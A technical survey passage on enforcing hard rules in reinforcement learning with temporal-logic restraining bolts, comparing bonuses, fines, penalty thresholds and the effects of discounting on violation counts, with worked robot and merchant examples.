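The same bias appears in experiments that don't involve rules. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive, negative and neutral rewards for agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit and the agents failed to learn the task in any environment.

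Tuning the bonus more carefully may not be practical. *ProRL* (2026) trains a model to produce a path of successive recommendations. Because the rewards for individual steps were mostly positive, the model quickly settled on the longest paths, of about ten steps. *ProRL* then subtracted a fixed amount from each step's reward, trying values from 0 to 1, but only a very narrow range worked, even with a single reward. Tuning a bolt's bonus would be harder still, because the bonus also has to be large enough to enforce the rule.

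A designer who prefers bonuses can instead calculate rewards as if all runs were equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) does this for learned rewards by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the task ends and never leaves, and where each step earns 0. For a bolt, a compliant agent would have to keep earning r in that state, or receive the equivalent lump sum of r / (1 − γ) at the end. Every compliant run would then earn the same total from the bolt, regardless of its length. At γ = 0.9, the merchant would earn 10r whether it goes to market or stalls, so the bonus would again work like a fine.

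### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues choose to punish violations. Each formula in their normative restraining bolt describes a violation and carries a negative reward. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as a statement that failing to fulfil it brings a sanction.

The designer obtains a violation formula by negating the rule. "Whenever β, then α" becomes "eventually, β and not α", which for the merchant means that at some step it is at a tree and extracts. Neufeld and colleagues call a duty of this kind punctual, because it applies at the moment when β is true. They also cover two kinds of duty with a deadline δ:

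- A maintenance obligation requires α to stay true from β until δ. Its violation formula is "eventually (β and (¬δ until ¬α))", meaning that α fails before the deadline has come.
- An achievement obligation requires α to become true at least once between β and δ. Its violation formula is "eventually (β and (¬α until δ))", meaning that the deadline comes with α still undone.

Once an "eventually" formula becomes true, it remains true, so its automaton stays in the accepting state and the bolt would keep penalizing an agent long after it had stopped breaking the rule. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For a punctual or achievement obligation, it returns to its initial state, ready to detect the next violation. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. The bolt then penalizes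 the agent again at each further step of the violation and stops when the agent complies.

The 2024 paper adds these resets as a separate mechanism, and Neufeld and colleagues later build them into the product's transition function. Logicians have met a similar difficulty with recurring duties, such as paying rent. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an approach that creates a new instance of a norm once someone has violated it.

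The designer still has to choose which proposition to put in the formula. If c means "the robot is in the corridor" and each trip includes three steps inside, a punctual ban on c produces three penalties per trip, one for each step. At γ = 0.95, each penalty then has to exceed only about 1.69, whereas a single penalty at the entrance would have to exceed about 4.83.

### Duties that apply after a violation

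Separate penalties are useful when one rule covers what the agent should do after breaking another. Philosophers call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. If a designer joins both rules into one formula with "and", breaking the main rule makes the whole formula false, so the agent gains nothing by following the secondary rule.

Neufeld and colleagues tested separate fines with a "pacifist" merchant on a larger map. The merchant was fined 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not giving up its goods when attacked there. They set up the map so that the merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area. The trained merchant unloaded its goods there and stayed out of a second dangerous area, which it could avoid.

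The main duty carries a smaller fine than the duty to surrender all goods, because a fine has to outweigh what the agent gains by the violation. A merchant that surrenders gives up its goods and also loses task reward for unloading anywhere but the market, so it gains a lot by refusing. The numbers in a bolt are therefore a poor guide to how important the designer considers each rule.

The reset matters in this example too. Without it, the merchant would have kept incurring the penalty for the first dangerous area wherever it went, and Neufeld and colleagues note that it would not have avoided the second.

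Neural networks can also learn such duties. In one Pac-Man experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, one rule forbade eating ghosts, a conflicting rule required eating one early in the game, and a third required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating any. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common method for neural networks, ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop afterwards 0.003 times per game. Without any rules, they failed to stop about 3.4 times per game.

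### Permissions that cancel a fine

A permission in a normative restraining bolt is an exception to a prohibition, implemented as a reward that cancels the penalty. The "environmentally friendly" merchant loses 100 for taking wood, but gains 100 if it takes wood while carrying none. It therefore has no net penalty for its first load and a penalty of 100 for its second, and after training it took wood exactly once.

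This positive reward does not bring back stalling. Any action that meets the conditions for the exception also triggers the fine, so the merchant never receives the reward alone. But the two amounts have to match. With a reward of 120 and a fine of 100, the merchant would gain a net 20 by using its permission.

The method needs resets here too. Without them, both automata would stay in their accepting states after the first load. The reward and the fine would cancel at every later step, and the merchant could keep taking wood with no net penalty.

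The agent must also be able to recognise the permitted case. In Pac-Man, a permission to eat blue ghosts left only orange ones forbidden. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network, ate about 1.9 blue ghosts per game, roughly as many as without rules. The number of orange ghosts they ate fell from 1.85 to 0.05. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation also avoided orange ghosts, but ate only 0.73 blue ones per game. Neufeld and colleagues think these agents had more trouble telling the ghosts apart.

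In the third case from the merchant's world, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset or receive a penalty of 50, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. All these amounts came from trial and error, but later work computes them.

### One fine, a fine for each entry, or a continuing fine

The reset rule also determines how large the fine has to be. Each threshold below is the fine whose discounted total, at γ = 0.95, equals the 19.3 that the delivery robot gains by using the corridor on every trip.

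| When the bolt fines the robot | Total cost of the fines | Threshold for P | Effect of a further entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the first entry | 0.90P | 21.4 | No further cost |
| At every entry | 3.99P | 4.83 | Another fine of P |
| At every step from the first entry onwards | 18.05P | 1.07 | No additional cost |

The threshold of 1.07 also applies to the original bolt's bonus, because a bonus of 1.07 per step is equivalent to a single fine of 21.4.

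The continuing fine works with the smallest number only because it is applied more often, so the smaller number is not a reason to prefer it. The important difference comes after the first violation. A one-off fine then no longer deters the robot, as in the case of the false alarm. A continuing fine doesn't either, because it is the same whether or not the robot enters again.

A robot with an optimal policy in a predictable building would never make that first entry, but a real robot might slip, or a person might push it through the door. It would then follow whatever it had learned for the "broken" state of the automaton. Under a one-off or continuing fine, the best policy in that state is to use the corridor on every trip. With a fine of 5 for each entry, the robot goes back to the legal route on its next trip.

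If the robot can end its run, a continuing fine can also make it quit early, the opposite of stalling. Once the rule is broken, each further delivery through the corridor earns 10 but takes five steps, each with the fine. If P is above about 1.80, stopping is better than making another delivery. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* reports a similar case in its imitation experiments. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In the GoToDoor environment, they produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards but a lower success rate, because some agents ended the episode without completing the task.

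### Paying the bonus at the end

If the original bolt uses the proposition Done to reward compliance only at the end of the episode, a longer run earns no extra bonus, and discounting favors finishing sooner. For the merchant, a final bonus B adds Bγ¹⁰ to the value of obeying and Bγ¹⁵ to the value of stalling, so stalling is never better. Obeying is better than taking the wood once B exceeds 50 / γ⁶ + 100, or about 194 at γ = 0.9.

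The agent may then finish too soon. Suppose the merchant could abandon its journey at step 1 and collect the bonus for having taken no wood. Quitting would be better than obeying for any B above about 137, so with a bonus of 194 the merchant would quit at once. The designer can prevent this by writing a formula that requires the merchant both to reach the market and to keep the rule.

Discounting causes a more serious problem in long runs. At γ = 0.95, a bonus 100 steps away is worth 0.6% of its face value. In a 100-step run, the final bonus has to exceed about 3,240 to keep the robot out of the corridor from the start, while a fine of 4.83 per entry would do the same. The required bonus also grows with the length of the run, so a bonus of 1,000 is enough for 70 steps but not for 100. Because the first entry forfeits the whole bonus, the robot again has no reason to stay out afterwards.

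With a γ close to 1, the loss is small. De Giacomo and colleagues used γ = 0.999 in their experiments, so a bonus 100 steps away kept 90% of its value. They also limited stalling by ending each episode when the agent satisfied the formula or reached a maximum number of actions. Ending the episode on success suits a goal such as clearing columns in order, but not a prohibition such as "never enter the corridor", which the robot already satisfies at its first step.

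Even without discounting, a single reward at the end gives a learning algorithm little information about which of many actions earned or lost it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give part of the reward early, as the automaton progresses towards satisfying the formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the true-or-false verdict on a formula with a graded one, which produces a reward signal throughout the run. But if those intermediate rewards are positive at every step of a compliant run, the agent again has a reason to prolong the run.

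## Can a finite weight enforce a rule exactly?

A finite weight can enforce a rule exactly if the decision problem is finite and fixed. The product then always has a threshold weight above which every optimal policy meets the hard constraint. With continuous actions, raising the weight may bring violations closer to zero without eliminating them. If the designer has to choose the weight before knowing the environment, no finite weight works for every environment, even if each has a finite threshold.

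### The threshold in a finite product

Let V(π) be the task value of a policy π, and let D(π) be its discounted violation count, the expected number of violations, each multiplied by γ to the power of the step at which it occurs. (Whether this is the right way to count violations is a separate question.) If the bolt subtracts w for each violation, the agent maximises

V(π) − w × D(π).

A product with n states and m actions has mⁿ deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise. Let D* be the lowest count that any of them achieves, and let V* be the highest task value among the policies with that count. The hard constraint asks for exactly this pair. A policy whose count is above D* does worse than the best compliant policy if

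V(π) − w × D(π) < V* − w × D*,

which rearranges to

w > (V(π) − V*) / (D(π) − D*).

The numerator is the extra task value the agent gains by breaking the rule, and the denominator is the extra discounted violation. The denominator is positive, so the ratio is finite. The threshold weight w* is the largest of these ratios over all non-compliant policies, or zero if none gains anything. It exists because there are finitely many ratios.

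When the weight w is above w*, every non-compliant policy scores lower than the best compliant one. All compliant policies have the same constraint term, w × D*, so the agent chooses among them by task value alone, as the hard constraint requires. If w* is positive, then at any weight below it some non-compliant policy scores higher than every compliant one.

For the delivery robot, the ratio is 19.3 / 3.99, which gives the threshold of 4.83 found earlier. The proof also covers the robot on the wet floor, where D* is above zero.

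Randomising between policies can't raise the ratio above w*. A robot that takes the corridor on one trip in a million has a count very close to zero, but its gain shrinks in the same proportion, so the small count doesn't make the ratio large. In a finite discounted problem, the pair (V, D) for any randomised policy is a weighted average of the pairs for deterministic policies. The compliant policies in that average add no extra violation and no task value beyond V*. Each non-compliant one adds at most w* of task value per unit of extra violation, so the average can't exceed that rate.

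The hard constraint doesn't require randomised policies either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that a finite discounted problem with strictly ranked objectives always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

The proof does not give a practical way to find w*. A robot with four actions and only 100 states has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, too many to check one by one, so a designer needs either a more efficient algorithm or a bound that is easier to calculate.

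### A formula for worlds without chance

Massiani, Heim, Solowjow and Trimpe derive such a bound in *Safe Value Functions*. They assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the agent must never enter a set of failure states. For a bolt, the failure states would be the product states in which the automaton is in "broken".

They divide the states according to whether the agent can still avoid failure. From a viable state, some policy avoids it forever. From any other state, which can be called doomed, failure is certain whatever the agent does, as when the delivery robot is moving too fast to stop at the mouth of the corridor. The main assumption is that an agent in a doomed state fails within some fixed number of steps, T.

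For non-negative task rewards, a penalty is then large enough if it exceeds

[ R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

R_doomed is the highest task reward per step in a doomed state. R_leave is the highest reward for a step that doesn't end in a viable state, and R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that does. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy across all viable states. The bracket compares the most the agent could earn by giving up safety with the least it could earn by keeping it. Dividing by γ^T again allows for a penalty that comes up to T steps late.

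Suppose that task rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ = 0.95. The formula gives about 2.1 if failure is immediate, 16.2 if it can take 10 steps and 255 if it can take 50. Because the result grows so quickly with the longest time to failure, *Safe Value Functions* recommends penalising the earlier of two linked states. So a bolt's designer could penalise the robot for approaching the corridor faster than it can brake, instead of waiting until it is inside.

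Any penalty above the threshold T also works. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising it lowers only the value of unsafe policies. The same holds in a finite product with random transitions, because all compliant policies incur the same penalty. A designer who is unsure of T can therefore overestimate it without changing the optimal policy, although larger penalties may make learning harder.

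The formula is a sufficient bound, but in one of the paper's examples it is exact. A robot drives along a shelf and loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. Time is continuous, and each unit of delay multiplies a reward's value by about 0.37. With the shelf length and speed from the paper's plots, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit, 13.7 if it lasts two and 39.0 if it lasts three.

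In another example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Massiani and his co-authors put its position and speed on a grid of 401 by 301 points, set γ to 0.6 and computed the values for several task rewards:

- If the satellite earned 1 only at the exact position and speed that keep it in a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. It could reach that point from every viable state, and could not collect the reward from a doomed one.
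- If it earned 1 whenever it was near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111. The satellite could now collect rewards while passing through on its way to failure.
- If it instead lost 1 for moving fast and a little more for using its thruster, the penalty had to be 136.

Failure was the same event in all of these cases, but the required penalty varied by a factor of more than a hundred because of how the designers had written the task reward.

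### What the absence of chance contributes

In a deterministic world, a deterministic policy either fails for certain or never fails, so no action carries a small risk of failure. Once failure is inevitable, the discounted violation from that point on is at least γ^T, so the denominator in the threshold ratio cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem can therefore cover problems with infinitely many states and actions, where the argument from a finite list does not apply.

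*Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether its result holds in environments with randomness. It conjectures that the result does hold if there is a region where the agent can stay safe regardless of random outcomes, and that penalties make the agent's behaviour worse if there is no such region. It also leaves open whether the result holds when a neural network approximates the values, since lowering the network's estimates for states from which failure is unavoidable may also change its estimates for safe states.

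Their result depends on the risk limit being exactly zero. In their smallest example, the agent can take an action that earns 1 and then leads to failure, and the discount factor γ is 0.1. If the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, the best permitted policy takes this action with probability 0.1. No penalty makes the agent prefer that probability. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good, including those above 0.1, which the limit forbids.

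The delivery robot has the same difficulty if the building's management lets it use the corridor on an average of one trip in ten. A fixed limit on entries per run is easier to enforce. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) handles the requirement that a run never contain more than k violations by tracking the remaining allowance in the agent's state. A bolt can do this with an automaton that counts entries and moves to "broken" at entry k + 1. Exceeding the allowance is then an ordinary violation, so the finite threshold applies.

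### A bound from the violation gap

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that allows for randomness. The rules are formulas of ordinary temporal logic over infinite traces, and a run satisfies a rule if it visits an accepting state of the automaton infinitely often. The agent receives a constraint reward of 1 for each such visit, discounted by the number of earlier visits instead of the number of steps. It maximises its task value plus a weight times its constraint value.

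They assume a violation gap ε. In their setting, this means that the highest possible constraint value exceeds that of every policy that falls short of it by more than ε. Any weight above

(Rmax − Rmin) / (ε × (1 − γ))

is then sufficient. Giving up compliance costs the agent more than ε in constraint value, and the weight turns that loss into more than (Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ), the largest possible gain in task value.

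The bound divides the largest conceivable gain by the smallest violation, although a single policy seldom has both. If the delivery robot could only choose between using the corridor on every trip and never using it, the gap in its violation count would be 3.99. The bound would then be 200 / 3.99, or about 50, roughly ten times the true threshold of 4.83. But ε has to cover every policy available to the agent. One deterministic policy might send the robot around the building for 100 steps, then into the corridor, where it stays. Its discounted violation count is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which raises the bound to about 33,800. The true threshold doesn't change, because this policy makes no deliveries and the penalty therefore has no gain to offset.

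If the agent can choose any randomised policy, it can use the corridor as rarely as it likes, so there is no gap. The theorem then doesn't apply, although the finite product still has its threshold. Shah and colleagues describe their assumption as sufficient but not necessary, and show that it always holds when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. A designer can therefore measure the gap over only deterministic policies.

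They also varied the weight in an experiment. The agent moves freely on a plane and has to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region without ever entering a blue one. Small purple regions scattered over the plane provide the task reward. A visit to the accepting state means the agent has completed a round of the three regions.

| Weight | Average visits to the accepting state | Average task reward |
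|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

Raising the weight from 200 to 300 made the agent follow the rule instead of ignoring it, and cut its task reward by almost half. Raising it again to 400 made little difference compared with the spread of the results. In a separate test, an agent trained on the rule alone made 2.2 visits and collected a task reward of 27.4, so the agent with a weight of 300 already followed the rule about as well as this training method allowed.

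A threshold would produce a jump like this, but the experiment doesn't test the bound. The value of ε is unknown for this environment, so there is no predicted weight to compare with 300. The agent also used randomised policies and continuous actions, so a gap may not exist. Some of the jump may come from learning, if a lower weight gave the agent too little reward to keep practising a long sequence of visits.

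Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for their assumption are often unknown, so a designer may be unable to verify that the trained agent maximises the constraint value. They treat the weight as a setting to tune, for instance by raising it until the agent satisfies the constraint well enough, and say they have no systematic way to choose it. Their constraint value is also an approximation. A policy that maximises it comes close to the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula if the discount factor for visits is close enough to 1.

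### Why strict priority cannot be a single reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a theorem that seems to rule out a finite threshold. They show that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace several rewards and a rule for combining them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Strict priority does not amount to a weighted sum, and neither does maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree or always conflict.

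The theorem and the finite threshold are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original objective, while the threshold weight only has to rank the right policies highest. Skalse and Abate note that this weaker requirement is easy to meet, since any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward.

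In the delivery robot example, a fine of 5 gives the legal route a value of 14.9, the corridor 14.3, and standing still all day 0. Strict priority would rank standing still above the corridor, because a robot that never moves never breaks the rule. A fine above about 8.57 would produce the same ranking of those two. But strict priority also ranks standing still above a robot that takes the legal route and enters the corridor on one trip in a million, and that robot's summed value stays near 14.9 unless the fine is enormous. For any finite fine, a robot that enters the corridor rarely enough will have a higher summed value than one that stands still.

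Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning algorithms seldom find an optimal policy in a complex environment, so a guarantee about optimal policies usually doesn't apply to the policy the agent learns. At a fine of 5, the corridor is worth only 4.4% less than the legal route, so a learner that comes within 5% of the optimum may still drive through the corridor on every trip.

A margin above the threshold helps with this. Suppose that the summed value of the learned policy falls short of the optimum by δ. Its extra task value is at most w* times its extra violation count, so the shortfall is at least (w − w*) times the extra count. It follows that

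extra discounted violation ≤ δ / (w − w*).

For a shortfall of 0.66, this allows the robot a count of 3.99 at a fine of 5, enough to take the corridor on every trip. At a fine of 50, it allows about 0.015. So when learning is imperfect, a finite weight enforces the rule only approximately, even in a finite product.

### One weight for every environment

Each finite product has its own threshold. Suppose that a shortcut gains the agent g in task value and leads to a violation with probability p, while the legal alternative carries no risk. Ignoring discounting, the agent avoids the shortcut only if

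w > g / p.

For any weight chosen in advance, there is an environment where p is smaller than g / w, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. With a gain of 1 and a weight of 1,000, the agent accepts any risk of violation below one in a thousand. In the earlier example of the urgent medicine, a fixed fine failed because the task reward could grow without limit. Here it fails even when the task reward stays between 0 and 1, if the violation is rare enough.

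Shakerinava and colleagues trace the problem to an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The axiom, continuity, concerns three outcomes, one good, one middling and one bad. It requires that some gamble between the good and the bad outcome be exactly as attractive as the middling outcome for certain. Suppose that a fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 5, and a trip that ends in the corridor −w. The robot is indifferent between a slow delivery and a fast one with risk r of ending up in the corridor when

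r = 5 / (10 + w).

At w = 1,000, the acceptable risk is about 0.5%. It shrinks as w grows but stays above zero for every finite w.

An axiom called Safety First replaces continuity. Under it, any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe gamble. Representing these preferences provably takes two numbers, the probability of safety and an ordinary utility. The agent compares the probabilities first, and considers the utilities only if the probabilities are equal.

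Under any finite weight, the agent will therefore accept a range of small risks for a given gain. A particular finite product may have no policy whose risk falls in that range, and then the weight enforces the rule exactly. Shakerinava and colleagues allow for this by noting that a simpler, single reward may suffice if the environment is known and fixed. Their own analysis concerns preferences that hold in any environment.

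Skalse and Abate find the same pattern for instructions about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies as the instruction does, for example by listing the states from which return is possible. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works for all environments. They consider environment-specific rewards of little practical use, because writing one takes the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

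The office manager could still fix one weight for many robots and buildings if every shortcut had a guaranteed maximum gain and a guaranteed minimum for its probability of violation p, as in the bounds for late or uncertain fines. A cap on the task reward is not enough without the guarantee on p.

### Continuous actions

Suppose now that the robot can choose any speed a between 0 and 1 as it passes the corridor on a polished floor. It earns a for driving at speed a, and slides into the corridor with probability a². The hard constraint demands a speed of 0, which is the only safe choice. The agent instead maximises

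a − w × a².

The derivative is 1 − 2wa, so for any w of at least 0.5 the best speed is 1 / (2w). At that speed the probability of a violation is 1 / (4w²), which is above zero for every finite weight. The robot slides into the corridor once in a hundred passes at w = 5, once in ten thousand at w = 50, and once in a million at w = 500.

The proof for finite products fails here because there are infinitely many policies. The ratio of gain to violation at speed a is a / a² = 1 / a, which grows without limit as the robot slows down, so the threshold weight is infinite. A designer who accepts a small violation probability q can reach it with w = 1 / (2√q).

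This problem arises when the violation shrinks faster than the gain as the agent approaches compliance, not whenever actions are continuous. If the probability of sliding were a instead of a², the ratio would be 1 at every speed, and any weight above 1 would stop the robot.

Shakerinava and colleagues give a path-planning example in which the violation is the part of the path inside an unsafe region. Under strict priority, the agent goes around the region, but under the penalty in their example, it cuts through. For some shapes, a heavier penalty would keep the agent out. If the region is a disc, going around the edge is at most π/2 times as long as going straight across, so a penalty that adds 0.58 metres to the path's length for each metre inside is enough to keep the shortest path outside.

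Dividing the actions into steps also restores a finite threshold. If the robot can only choose speeds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the largest ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and any weight above 10 makes it stop. With steps of 0.01, the weight has to exceed 100. The threshold depends on how finely the designer divides the actions, so a weight that works on a coarse grid may fail on the real machine.

Shah and colleagues write that without a gap, when no policy reaches the highest constraint value, the agent keeps improving its compliance at the expense of the task as the weight grows. Successive policies could in theory earn very different task rewards, but the researchers did not see this instability in their experiments.

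Smooth motion can undermine the formula for deterministic worlds too. In a common model of a walking robot, there are states from which a fall is certain but can take arbitrarily many steps. No T covers all these states, so the formula yields no finite penalty. *Safe Value Functions* argues that such models are unrealistic at the boundary between falling and not falling, and that in practice a walker that can avoid a fall at all can stop within two steps.

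### An infinite penalty

If every finite weight fails in some environment, an infinite one might work. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) takes this approach to constraints that must hold with probability one. It subtracts λ from the reward for each forbidden step and defines a policy's value as the limit as λ goes to infinity. The limit is necessary because a forbidden step that never happens would otherwise contribute zero times infinity, which is undefined. Any policy with a positive probability of violation, however small, then has a value of minus infinity, and the best remaining policy solves the constrained problem.

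An infinite penalty reproduces the first form of the hard constraint, in which the agent can avoid every violation, but not the second. On the wet floor every policy carries some risk of a violation, so every policy is worth minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a thousand to a risk of one in two.

A bolt cannot add an infinite penalty to a reward, because infinity is not a number. Castellano and colleagues therefore split the value into the ordinary task value and a separate function that is zero for safe policies and minus infinity for unsafe ones. The agent can learn this function without using the task reward, and a large task reward cannot outweigh it.

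*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) argues that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because an action is either safe or not. In the simplest version of the problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several machines and drops any machine that causes damage even once. It never drops a safe machine, and it finds all the unsafe ones in a finite expected time. But it learns that a machine is unsafe only when the machine causes damage. If that happens with probability p on each try, the agent needs 1 / p tries on average to find out. A machine that causes damage once in a million tries therefore takes a million tries on average to detect. Similarly, a penalty for a violation that rare would need a weight of a million to offset a gain of 1.

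## What does discounting do to the count of violations?

Above the threshold weight, every optimal policy has the lowest possible discounted violation count, in which a violation at step t adds γ^t instead of 1. Raising the weight further, even without limit, does not make the agent minimise the undiscounted count.

Discounting does no harm when the agent can avoid every violation, because a discounted count of zero still means that the agent never breaks the rule. But if some violation is unavoidable, the policy with the lowest discounted count may be neither the one most likely to keep the rule nor the one that breaks it least often.

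Suppose that the delivery robot starts on a wet floor that slopes towards the closed corridor. The bolt fines it for each step it spends inside, and it has three plans:

- **Plan A:** It drives off at once. With probability 0.5 it slides into the corridor at step 1 and leaves at the next step.
- **Plan B:** It brakes. It slips slowly downhill, enters the corridor for certain at step 50 and leaves at the next step.
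- **Plan C:** It reverses. With probability 0.2 it slides in and is stuck there from step 1 to step 10.

| Plan | Probability of ever breaking the rule | Expected number of violations | Discounted count, γ = 0.9 | Discounted count, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.605 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.89 |

At γ = 0.9, plan B is optimal for every large enough weight, even though it is the only plan that is certain to break the rule. Changing the weight can't fix this, because the weight multiplies all three counts by the same factor. Raising it can even make a violation more likely. If the robot has only plans A and B, and A earns 10 more in task value, A is optimal until the weight reaches about 22.5. Above that, the robot switches to B, and the probability of a violation rises from 0.5 to 1.

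At γ = 0.99, a large weight makes the agent choose plan A. The counts for A and B are equal when 0.5γ = γ⁵⁰, which gives γ ≈ 0.986. As γ approaches 1, the discounted count approaches the expected number of violations, which is lowest for A, rather than the probability of ever breaking the rule, which is lowest for C. To make the agent minimise that probability, the bolt would have to penalise only the first violation, and γ would have to be high enough. At γ = 0.99, the counts for A, B and C would then be 0.495, 0.605 and 0.198. But a robot that had already broken the rule would then have no reason to stay out afterwards.

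The discounted count is the right measure when the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Then γ^t is the probability that the run lasts until step t, so the discounted count equals the expected number of violations before the run ends. A robot with a 10% chance of shutting down at each step would be right to choose plan B. But if the robot works all day, γ = 0.9 makes it neglect violations that will happen.

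### What the 2025 theorem proves

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) give each norm its own reward of −1 per violation. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state of the product, it achieves the highest possible value for every norm at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. This follows because the highest expected discounted sum of −1s is the negative of the lowest expected discounted sum of 1s.

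The theorem does not show that the policy has the smallest probability of ever violating a norm or the smallest expected number of violations. The paper's abstract and conclusions say that the policy minimises norm violations, without the word "discounted". But if plans A, B and C were the only options at γ = 0.9, plan B would be maximally compliant. The paper's definitions allow γ = 1, where the discounted count equals the expected number of violations, provided that number is finite. Even then, the theorem does not cover the probability of ever violating a norm, because the automata reset and count repeated violations.

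A maximally compliant policy exists if every product state has some action that is best for all the norms at once. When norms conflict, Neufeld and colleagues rank them and apply strict priority to their discounted violation counts. Because of the discounting, delaying an unavoidable violation of the top norm by one step lowers that norm's count, so strict priority favors the delay no matter how many violations of lower-ranked norms it causes.

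Delaying a violation can also lower the discounted count when only one norm is violated. In one of their experiments, the merchant has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market before sunset, and the deadline ranks above the ban on dangerous areas. If waiting at home breaks no norm, the policy with the lowest discounted count crosses at the last moment that still meets the deadline. The delay doesn't prevent the violation, because the merchant enters the area either way.

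### Choosing a high enough discount factor

For any one finite problem, a high enough γ corrects the count. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite Markov decision process has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1. A policy that is optimal at any γ above this factor stays optimal at every higher γ. They use the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last such point below 1, and the ranking never changes beyond it. For plans A and B, that point is 0.986.

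Suppose the agent's only reward is −1 per violation, and some policy has a finite expected number of violations. If γ is above the Blackwell discount factor, an optimal policy minimizes the expected discounted count at that γ and at every higher γ below 1, so it also minimizes the expected undiscounted count.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound on this factor, but computing it requires the problem's transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent does not know. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of rewards and γ made without knowing these probabilities can always work. For the goal of eventually reaching a certain state, they construct an environment with unspecified transition probabilities. Whatever rewards and γ the designer chooses, some probabilities make a policy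 with the highest discounted reward less likely to reach the goal than another policy. This remains true even if the rewards depend on the whole history, so a larger automaton does not help. The proof also extends to prohibitions.

The corridor rule shows why. Suppose that one route carries a 1% risk of sliding into the corridor at the first step and is safe from then on. On the other route the robot runs a risk q at every step for ever, so it is certain to slide in eventually. If the bolt fines only the first violation, the discounted counts are

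0.01γ for the first route, and γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)) for the second.

With q at one in 100,000 and γ = 0.99, these come to 0.0099 and about 0.001, and a large weight selects the route that is certain to fail. The first route has the lower count only if

γ > (1 − 100q) / (1 − q),

or about 0.9990. With q at one in a million, γ has to exceed about 0.9999. For any γ that the designer fixes in advance, a small enough q makes the agent choose the wrong route.

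Some methods correctly translate temporal-logic goals into discounted rewards once γ is large enough. Alur and colleagues point out that how large γ must be again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### What discounting gains for learning

Minimising the probability of violation directly has its own difficulty. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learning algorithm can have a certain sample guarantee only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee is that the algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. It is therefore possible for "stay out of the corridor for the next 100 steps" but not for "never enter the corridor".

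The argument uses a pair of environments with two actions each. One action leads to a good state with probability p per step, and the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. The two environments are identical except that the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000.

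This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because the agent can ignore the distant future. At γ = 0.99, an event at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004. Alur and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of robustness. A small error in the estimated transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly, but the probability of never breaking a rule can fall from 1 to 0 when the risk per step rises from zero to any positive number. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving almost no weight to late violations, which can also cause it to misrank policies.

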